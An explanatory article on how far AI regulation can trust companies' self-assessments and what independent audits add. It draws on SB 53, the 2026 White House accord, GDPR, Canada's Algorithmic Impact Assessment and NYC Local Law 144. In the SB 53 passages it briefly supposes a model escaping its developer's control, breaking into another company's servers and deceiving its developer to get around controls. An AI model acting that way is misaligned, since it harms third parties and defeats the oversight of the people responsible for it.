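# How reliable is self-assessment in AI regulation, and what can independent audits add?

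## What are self-assessment and third-party audit?

In AI regulation, self-assessment is an organisation's own judgement of whether its AI system meets a requirement or poses a risk. A third-party audit is a check of the system against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor uses it and has no stake in the result. Long before AI, manufacturers declared that their own products met safety rules, and outside accountants checked company books. Much AI regulation relies on self-assessment, and people disagree about how far to trust it and whether third-party audits would help.

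A company sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer enters two hundred applications, and a recruiter reads the ranked list from the top and probably never reaches the bottom. If the software pushes women, older people, or anyone with a gap in their employment down the list, the applicants will not learn of it, and the employer may not either. Five parties could check the software: the company itself, the employer that bought it, an auditor whom the company hires, a private body that the state has designated for such work (a "notified body" in EU law), or a regulator. They see different evidence and have different amounts to lose from a bad result.

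### Who does the checking

The usual terms for sorting them come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for products and services of every kind. An assessment is first-party if the organisation that provides the product carries it out. It is second-party if the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. It is third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The software company is therefore a first party, the employer is a second party, and the hired auditor and the notified body are third parties.

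In this scheme, a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, even if the consultant belongs to a separate firm. ISO/IEC list regulators among their examples of second parties because regulators represent the interests of users. That classification is defensible but not much help in a discussion of law, where it is better to treat regulators separately because they can have powers that no customer has, such as ordering a product off the market.

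Writers on AI also define these terms differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the EU, uses "second-party" for auditors under contract to the developer, including the large consulting firms, and "third-party" only for those with no contract at all, such as academics and campaign groups. By that definition, the hired auditor in the example is a second party rather than a third. ISO/IEC's definition is more practical for regulation, because an auditor with inside access to a company will usually have some contract with it. But the other definition reflects a real concern that whoever pays the auditor may influence the findings.

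The effect of a contract between an auditor and a company depends on its terms. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) compares two outside audits of hiring software. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing company ORCAA. HireVue put the report behind a legal agreement, and the report did not state how much influence HireVue had over the wording of the findings. Pymetrics engaged academic researchers, who published their contract, protocol and budget. The money went to their university as a research grant before they delivered any results, and pymetrics could not edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to an apparent conflict of interest. ISO/IEC's distinction between independence, which means freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality, which means objectivity about the outcome, helps explain the objection.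 An auditor can be independent without being impartial, for instance if it hopes to be hired again the next year.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Bogen complains that people in the field use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and several other terms interchangeably. Some of the differences between these terms are matters of taste. For example, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" rather than "audit" partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Other differences matter a good deal, as a small calculation shows.

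Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The women's shortlisting rate (20%) divided by the men's (30%) is about 0.67. Calculating this ratio is an *evaluation*, a term that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An evaluation does not determine whether a ratio of 0.67 is acceptable.

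An *audit* checks a system or company against a criterion set beforehand. In American employment testing, Bogen notes, the common threshold is a ratio of 0.8, so a ranking that scores 0.67 falls short. Audits can also cover matters that no such calculation would reveal, such as whether the company keeps proper records or has anyone reading complaints. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes three conditions that an audit must satisfy in aerospace: the auditors come from outside, they follow a traceable process under a standard, and they test at the level at which the requirement applies, so a rule about the whole system requires a test of the whole system. Many exercises called AI audits lack the outside auditor or the fixed standard and are more accurately called evaluations.

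The same people need not do both jobs. Buck, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, separates generating facts from analysing evidence and doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills are so different. Someone who is good at testing ranking software for bias may not be especially good at judging whether a company's whole safety case is sound.

*Certification*, which comes after the audit, is a third party's formal statement that the product has met the requirements. When the company makes such a statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, stress that testing and inspection only produce information and include no such statement. A laboratory report on the ranking software is therefore not a certificate. ISO/IEC point out that a certificate is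 not a legal guarantee. It can also lapse, which matters for software that changes every few weeks. The issuer may have to repeat its checks to keep the certificate valid, and can suspend or withdraw it.

*Accreditation* is formal confirmation that an auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, and staff from similar bodies may assess them as peers. Independent checks therefore don't completely remove the reliance on self-assessment, because even a well-designed chain of them has a self-assessment at the top.

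### Why regulators depend on companies

The main reason regulators leave the checking to companies, despite the obvious conflict of interest, is that the company holds nearly everything a checker would need. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven things that AI companies typically have and their challengers in court lack: the model, the data, the documentation, logs of the system's behavior in use, expertise, computing power, and testing software. In the paper's hiring example, an outsider trying to reproduce a suspicious imbalance in an automated ranking might need access to query the system, knowledge of how the employer set it up, and a sample of real applications, none of which a rejected applicant has.

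Cen and colleagues also note that a challenger in a lawsuit must show why access is necessary before a court will order it, and often can't do this without the withheld material. A regulator with inspection powers faces a milder version of this problem, because it needs to know a fair amount about a system before it can ask for the right documents.

A self-assessment by either the developer or the deployer of an AI system alone will be incomplete, because each lacks information the other has. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes upstream from downstream information. The developer holds upstream information, such as training data, design documents and test records. Downstream information, such as complaints, operating logs and evidence of what human overseers actually do, arises where people deploy and use the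 system. A company that sells hiring software may know exactly how its model scores a CV, but not that recruiters at one client never scroll past the tenth name. The employer may know how its recruiters use the software but not how the model scores CVs, and it often cannot judge what the seller tells it. Public bodies that buy AI, for instance, depend heavily on vendors' disclosures and have limited technical expertise, as *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) explains.

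*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a paper on supervised test programmes for AI in the EU, reports that national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. Defenders of self-assessment tend to overlook the paper's other finding, that developers themselves may lack the expertise to assess their systems beyond the immediate performance figures and find the legal requirements hard to interpret.

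There is a similar information gap for the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the models did on internal tests, while policymakers often do not. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example by security concerns. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may have credibility but often lack access. A regulator that needs an answer quickly will generally ask the company.

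### What self-assessment does well

Besides being necessary, self-assessment is quicker and cheaper than third-party audit, because the people who do it already work at the organization, know the system and don't need a confidentiality agreement before they can open a file. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government review of AI accountability, concludes that internal evaluation is more mature and robust than independent evaluation, and that it is likely to be the starting point for outside evaluators in many cases.

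The strongest argument for self-assessment is timing. Companies rarely disclose products they are still building, so for much of a system's life only insiders can examine it. A developer who notices in the second month that a model for ranking job applicants penalizes employment gaps can remove the variable responsible before any employer buys the software. An outsider might not find the same fault until two years later, after applicants have been rejected. Bogen observes that insiders can also trace a fault to its cause and try a remedy immediately. Their records give later auditors something to work from.

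Industry groups told NTIA that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough, because companies would not look as hard for faults they had to disclose. The groups have an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible.

Carnahan and Phelps write that, for ordinary products, a supplier's own declaration of conformity is generally used where the consequences of failure are low, where sellers of defective goods face suitable penalties, or where there is a working way to remove such goods from the market. Their companion guide, *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (2018), advises officials to weigh the risk of non-compliance against the time and money everyone would spend on proving compliance, and to consider the industry's record and whether the threat of liability deters violations. By these criteria, hiring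 software is not an especially good candidate for self-declaration, because a recall can stop it from ranking future applicants but cannot give past applicants the interviews they missed.

### Four tests of reliability

Whether an assessment deserves trust depends on whether it is accurate, complete, and comparable with others, and whether a bad result has consequences.

An assessment is accurate if a competent outsider with the same access would reach the same answer. It can be inaccurate because of dishonesty, error, or the lack of an agreed way of measuring. Bogen recounts how the lending company Upstart and an outside monitor of its lending model reached an impasse over whether a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy was available. This could have happened without either side lying, because they could not agree on how the measurements should account for statistical uncertainty.

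An assessment can be true in every line and still mislead because it is incomplete. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. Similarly, suppose the ranking software's top 100 applicants are 55 men and 45 women. The ratio is 45/55, or about 0.82, which clears the 80% mark, even though the same software has a ratio of 0.67 for its top 50. A company that reports only the 0.82 gives a correct figure but hides the shortfall in the top 50. Bogen's worry about self-assessment is largely that organisations left to choose their own tests may choose the ones most likely to come out well.

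A buyer or a regulator will also want to compare one company's result with another's. Internal audits make this difficult because, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out, organisations carry them out in different ways and seldom show the results to outsiders. Where no common standard exists, NTIA considers it critical to disclose an audit's scope and method, so that readers can at least tell whether two figures measure the same thing. Buck argues that easy comparison between developers helps put pressure on them but also makes them less willing to share private information with the assessor.

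Finally, the result has to affect what someone does. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) holds that an effective external audit must end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act. The same is true of a self-assessment, but the people best placed to act on it are often the ones who would rather not. The software company may measure its ratio correctly, at every cut-off and by the same method as its competitors, and file the result. If no manager has to respond to the 0.67, and no customer or regulator sees it, the software will go on ranking applicants as before.

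## Why do many self-assessments and reports to regulators bind no one?

A software company that has measured a poor shortlisting ratio and filed it away may have no duty to do anything else. Rules on self-assessment can fail to bind a company in four ways. The assessment may be optional. It may be required, but the company may be free to ignore the result. The company may have to send the result to an authority whose staff need not read it. And if the company breaks one of these rules, nobody may be able to penalise it. Some schemes are strict on one of these points and require nothing on another, so calling an assessment "mandatory" doesn't show whether it binds anyone.

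### When nobody has to make the assessment

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's new official term for AI. The company signatories, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Their text fills one page and describes four "layers of controls and audits":

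1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It looks especially at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and at models that break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
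4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

The plan is sensible, and its fourth layer even gives the findings a reader with some authority, but its verbs are weak. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that screens foreign investment, criticizes them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, and Martin remarks that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. He finds the firmer word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly about standards.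 His reading is a little too harsh, since the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise by any ordinary standard, although they attached no consequence to breaking it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. When asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that would naturally pursue a company for breaking a public promise. The omission may mean little, because five days later he made the FTC's chairman one of the heads of a new AI task force, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

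That task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. But the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and without any it is hard to see what consequences a company would face for reporting late.

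The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define a qualified assessor, independence or a conflict of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can see that these definitions are missing. A firm could audit controls it had helped to design, or agree to examine only the controls that were likely to pass. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different worth.

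The first dates came on 3 December, when the White House published further commitments after a meeting between the task force and the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

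*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report in which Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord but still called the accord nonbinding. The meeting did add something outsiders can check, unlike a company's beliefs about what it should do, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But a company can meet that deadline just by signing a contract, and, as Stan notes, there is no date by which the auditors must finish. Oddly, the auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards that they would presumably audit against.

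It is uncertain how much the accord changes. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies had already done or promised some of what it covers. Martin compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, which were more detailed and have since been checked by researchers against what companies did.

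Some voluntary schemes also use government testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a more general framework with a review window of up to 30 days before a model's release. Government testers have no stake in a good result, so their tests should be more credible than a company's own. Like the accord, though, these schemes don't bind developers, because a developer can decline to take part. Even if it takes part, officials have no authority under the order to approve or block the release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*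 (2026).

Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, in August, the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a participating company agreed to or whether it complied.

Officials do have other powers. In June the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Forlini, this effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security. A developer that remembers this may not feel entirely free to refuse a test. But the testing scheme itself has no such power, and the pressure from export law depends on how officials choose to use it.

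### When the result need not change anything

California made much of this compulsory a year before the accord. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. The legislature acted because, according to its findings, the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

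The act covers "frontier developers", defined as those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a specified type,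 such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

The act sets no threshold for test results beyond which a developer must withhold a model. If a developer's tests show that a new model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer has to publish a summary of that finding, but the act does not forbid the release. The developer's own framework might forbid it, but the developer can rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outside evaluators are also optional, so a developer can simply report that it used none.

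SB 53's strongest clause imposes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty once the developer publishes it. But this rewards vagueness, because a developer can hardly break a promise to "consider all relevant evidence", unlike a promise not to release a model that scores above a stated threshold. The penalty is also small. For a company just over the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less.

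### When nobody has to read the report

Developers use their most capable models internally before they sell them, and SB 53 also covers this use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The act requires the office to set up a confidential channel for these summaries and to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, but it does not state a duty to review them. The omission may be deliberate, because the act does require the office to review developers' reports of "critical safety incidents". The office could therefore comply fully without reading any of the quarterly summaries. Journalists and academics could not read them instead, because AGORA's text of the act exempts the summaries from California's public records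 law. If an official did read one and was alarmed by it, the act would give them no power to demand the full assessment or to stop the company from using the model.

Incident reports get more attention. A developer must report an incident within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model, or loss of control over it, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke into another company's servers and did $20 million of damage but hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

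Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, the organisation's own conclusion determines whether the authority hears of the assessment at all. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. An employer would normally need one if its ranking software in effect decides who gets an interview. The employer describes what it will do with applicants' data, considers whether this is necessary and proportionate, lists the risks to applicants, and sets out its safeguards. It then judges whether a high risk would remain with those safeguards in place.

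If the employer concludes that a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. The authority has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can forbid the processing. If the employer concludes that its safeguards are good enough, it keeps the assessment in its own files unless the authority asks for it. An employer that writes "recruiters will read past the top of the list" and lowers the risk from high to moderate need not send anything to anyone. The authority will learn whether recruiters do so only from a complaint, if at all.

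Under the GDPR, an organisation that skips a required assessment, or fails to consult the regulator when it should, can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives the organisation a good reason to make the assessment, but less reason to reach a conclusion that would bring in the regulator and delay the project.

### When a breach carries no penalty

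SB 53 contains several duties without a penalty. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer, with revenue of $400 million, could break the act by concealing an incident and owe nothing under that clause.

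The best-known example for public bodies is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments must complete if they want to fully or partly automate administrative decisions. It does not apply to private companies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes how a department's answers determine its duties.

The department answers 65 weighted questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people up to 52. Questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision make up the rest. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the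 maximum risk score, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

If a department's system has a risk score of 95 out of 169, or 56%, it is at Level III. If the department gives itself 61 mitigation points, or 79% of those available, the system stays there. With 62 points, or just over 80%, the department may reduce the risk score to 80.75, or 48%, which moves the system down to Level II. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision about the person concerned at Level III, but allows the system to make it alone at Level II.

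A department can also get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer to a question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments that don't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it is the wrong rule for questions about risk, because a department that has never found out whether its system poses a certain risk gets the same score as if it did not.

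The level then determines whether an outsider reviews the system. Systems at Levels II to IV need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, but the department that commissions the review also chooses the reviewers. It must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before it puts the system into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a system that helps manage a workload of claims, with a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score is far below 80%, but the risk score was so low that this made no difference. The system was rated Level I, which requires neither a peer review nor notice to the people affected. The score may well be right, but the scheme does not require anyone outside the department to check the answers that produced it.

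The Canadian scheme is still more than a formality. Departments must apply the requirements for their level, repeat the assessment before the system goes live, and publish the final version, which is more than SB 53 requires for a developer's internal risk assessments. The consequences for a department that ignores these duties are less clear. An office within the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board may take any measures it considers appropriate that the Financial Administration Act allows. This leaves one part of government to decide whether to act against another. The directive sets no fine and creates no regulator outside the government to impose one.

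The Government of Canada recorded that participants in the third review of the directive, about two-thirds of them from the federal government, called for stronger oversight, better assessments and a public register of automated systems. Without such a list of the systems in use, outsiders can hardly notice that an assessment is missing.

Publishing assessments does give the people affected information they can use. The World Privacy Forum interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how Canada's immigration agency uses algorithms in decisions about clients. A court can set aside an unfair decision, and if the department has published an assessment, it may help a lawyer show how the department reached that decision.

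Britain's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026, also for the public sector, is guidance, so a team breaks no law by disregarding it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, note that it has teams treat risks through testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but leaves open how independent they must be. They propose a scale of auditors that rises from the team itself to a second team under the same management, then a separate organisation that the audited body pays, and finally an organisation that someone else appoints and pays. A colleague from another team under the same management would fit the British wording. Canada's rules are firmer because they tie peer review to a score, but they too let the department choose its reviewers.

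### Why governments choose tools like these

One reason is that governments lack people who can do the checking. Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody from outside to examine them. This lends some support to letting companies assess themselves, but less to exempting them from penalties, because an authority doesn't need to understand a model to penalise a company for failing to send a report.

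Another reason is the pace of change. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles that a congressional task force had set out for AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Officials can revise a questionnaire faster than legislators can amend a statute, and Canada's officials have revised theirs several times. As a compromise, SB 53 keeps the duties in law but requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions.

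Governments also fear slowing down a valuable industry. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and presented it as a race against China with no second place. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. California's legislators shared this worry to a lesser degree and wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

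The industry's influence is visible but harder to measure. Trump said he would choose someone to oversee the accord after consulting the companies. In August, officials went through the draft testing framework with the developers whose models it would cover. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

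The value of weak tools depends largely on whether they lead to stronger ones or are used instead of them. California is evidence that they can lead to stronger ones. Its legislators could require safety frameworks partly because companies had already shown they could write them. The accord's signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn their four layers into law "over time", and both Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start.

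Prospects are less promising at the federal level, where Congress is at an impasse and the president opposes legislation. Martin objects that a company will move staff and computing power to safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on making models more capable, and that a pledge does not change those returns. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on internet and society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Companies sometimes keep promises that cost them money, for the sake of their reputation or from conviction, but a scheme that relies on these motives will work best for companies that already have them, which need it least.

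### How a voluntary statement can become enforceable

A voluntary promise can sometimes have legal force, in the United States mainly through consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. These include a company's statements about itself, even those no law required it to make, if they are likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them.

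Facebook is the standard example. It told users they could keep certain information private and then, the FTC alleged, repeatedly allowed others to see it. A 2012 settlement put Facebook under an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The case also shows that the method is slow, since the original conduct led only to an order and the large penalty came seven years later.

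The wording of a promise strongly affects how easily it can be enforced. An agency would struggle to prove that a company did not "believe" that it "should" have an auditor, but could more easily prove that a company falsely announced in December that it had hired one. The new deadlines could therefore help with enforcement even though they are voluntary, especially if the companies repeat them in their own names. At present they come from a White House statement, and a company might argue that it never made that representation to consumers. SB 53 removes some of this doubt for large developers because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's own framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

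A contract can make a seller's self-assessment binding faster than regulation can. An employer buying ranking software could require the seller to guarantee a shortlisting ratio of at least 0.8 at every cut-off, let an auditor of the employer's choice test the software each year, and refund the price if it fails. Government departments are well placed to ask for such terms because they buy so much, but they may not get access for testing unless they ask for it before signing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to look at licensing terms early, since a supplier's trade secrets may limit their ability to test a system they have bought.

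Contracts can also weaken a public rule. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a federal agency could in principle agree to terms that override some of the developer's duties in California. Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. An employer that is satisfied with its shortlists has little reason to invoke the clause about the 0.8 ratio, and the applicants the software ranked near the bottom are not parties to the contract and will probably never see it.

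## How accurate are self-assessments when someone checks them?

A company that assesses its own software has an incentive to prefer a clean result, and the strength of that incentive depends partly on whether anyone else will check. Few outsiders have checked AI companies' self-assessments. Those who have mostly compared what companies published with what they had promised or were legally required to do, and rarely tested the systems themselves, so the overall error rate of AI self-assessments is unknown. These checks have still found several ways that companies' accounts go wrong, few of which involve outright lies.

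### When a false report pays

Suppose a company finds a fault in its software and considers reporting that there is none. Let *G* be its gain from the false report, such as the repair costs it avoids and the sales it keeps. Let *p* be the chance that someone independent checks the report, *s* the chance that the check finds the fault, and *F* the penalty if it does. The company's expected penalty is *p* × *s* × *F*, so if it cares only about money, it will file the false report whenever

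*G* > *p* × *s* × *F*.

Suppose the company sells software that ranks job applicants, and repairing the fault would cost it €2 million in work and lost contracts. The penalty is €15 million, on the scale of the fines in the EU AI Act, and a competent inspector finds such a fault four times out of five. To deter the company, *p* × 0.8 × €15 million must exceed €2 million, so *p* must be above about 17%, and the authority would have to check roughly one report in six. If its inspectors found the fault only two times out of five, it would have to check one in three.

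Frequent checks can't make up for a penalty that is too small. With a penalty of €1.5 million, the company would still gain more than it lost even if flawless inspectors checked every report. If the penalty *F* is zero, no rate of checking is a deterrent. This is the case for companies that break purely voluntary promises and for the smaller frontier developers in California, which have duties under SB 53 but face no fine under it.

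The formula assumes that the company keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. If the authority also makes it repair the fault, the company stands to lose *F* + *G*, and the rate of checking needed in the example falls from 17% to about 15%. Without a fine, though, a repair order is a weak deterrent, because a company caught filing a false report only has to pay for the repair it should have made at the start.

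Among other things, the model leaves out honest errors. A company that makes one believes its own report, so it doesn't weigh *G* against anything. A heavier fine might make such a company look harder for faults, or it might discourage looking if the law punishes only those who knew. The model also leaves out blind spots. A company can't report what none of its staff measured, or what one team knew and never told another.

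Reputation adds to *F*, because customers may leave a company after a scandal, but also to *G*, because a clean report attracts customers. Personal liability matters as well, because individuals sign the reports. An engineer who could lose a career over a false signature may refuse to sign even if the company would profit, whereas a manager whose bonus depends on the release date may sign even if the company would lose. So the formula is good for judging whether a scheme gives a dishonest company any reason to report honestly, but poor at predicting how many reports are false.

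An authority can also encourage honesty by lowering penalties for companies that report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), which added self-reporting to the economic model of law enforcement, supports this approach. Suppose the seller discovers that last year's version of its software, which it has since replaced, broke the law. If the authority checks 10% of sellers, staying silent has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.8 × €15 million, or €1.2 million. If the authority charges €1.1 million to any seller that comes forward, confessing is cheaper. Breaking the law still costs nearly as much as before, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

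Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages in letting companies report their own violations. The authority saves resources because it need not detect those that confess, and companies that confess face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. If 20 of 100 sellers break the law and confess, the authority can maintain a 10% inspection rate by checking 8 of the other 80 instead of 10 of the 100.

The discount works only if inspections continue. If nobody checks, a seller that stays silent pays nothing, so even a very low fine won't persuade it to report. The argument also applies better to past harm than to a fault in software still on sale. A seller that reports a current fault will have to pay the €2 million for repairs as well as the reduced fine, and a discount of €100,000 won't persuade it to report the fault.

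### Employers who decide whether the law applies

The best-studied AI case is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates ratios like the 0.67 in the earlier shortlisting example.

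The law requires a third-party audit, but each employer first decides for itself whether its software is the kind that needs one, and nobody reviews that self-assessment. Under the city's rules, the software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other considerations, including human judgement. The answer depends on how the employer uses the software, so two employers can buy the same product and truthfully give different answers. An employer whose recruiters never look past the first ten names on the software's list can also claim, with some plausibility, that humans make the decisions. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this discretion as "unfettered".

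*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what an outsider could learn under these rules. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and investigated 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching its website and its pages on two job sites for an audit report and a notice to candidates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

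They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published reports and 12 had published notices.

*Null Compliance* takes its title from its main point, that an outsider cannot tell whether the 95% of employers without a public audit report were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use the software the law covers, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its software falls outside it, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some of them were surely right. One employer had posted an audit report with a long disclaimer in which it argued that it hadn't needed an audit.

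The study has two limits. Employers that hire Cornell graduates tend to offer professional jobs, and software may play a larger part in hiring for warehouses or call centres. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Even with these limits, the findings undermine the law's basic idea that job seekers would read the audits and choose accordingly, because trained students clicked through an average of 19 pages in search of an audit report and often failed to find one.

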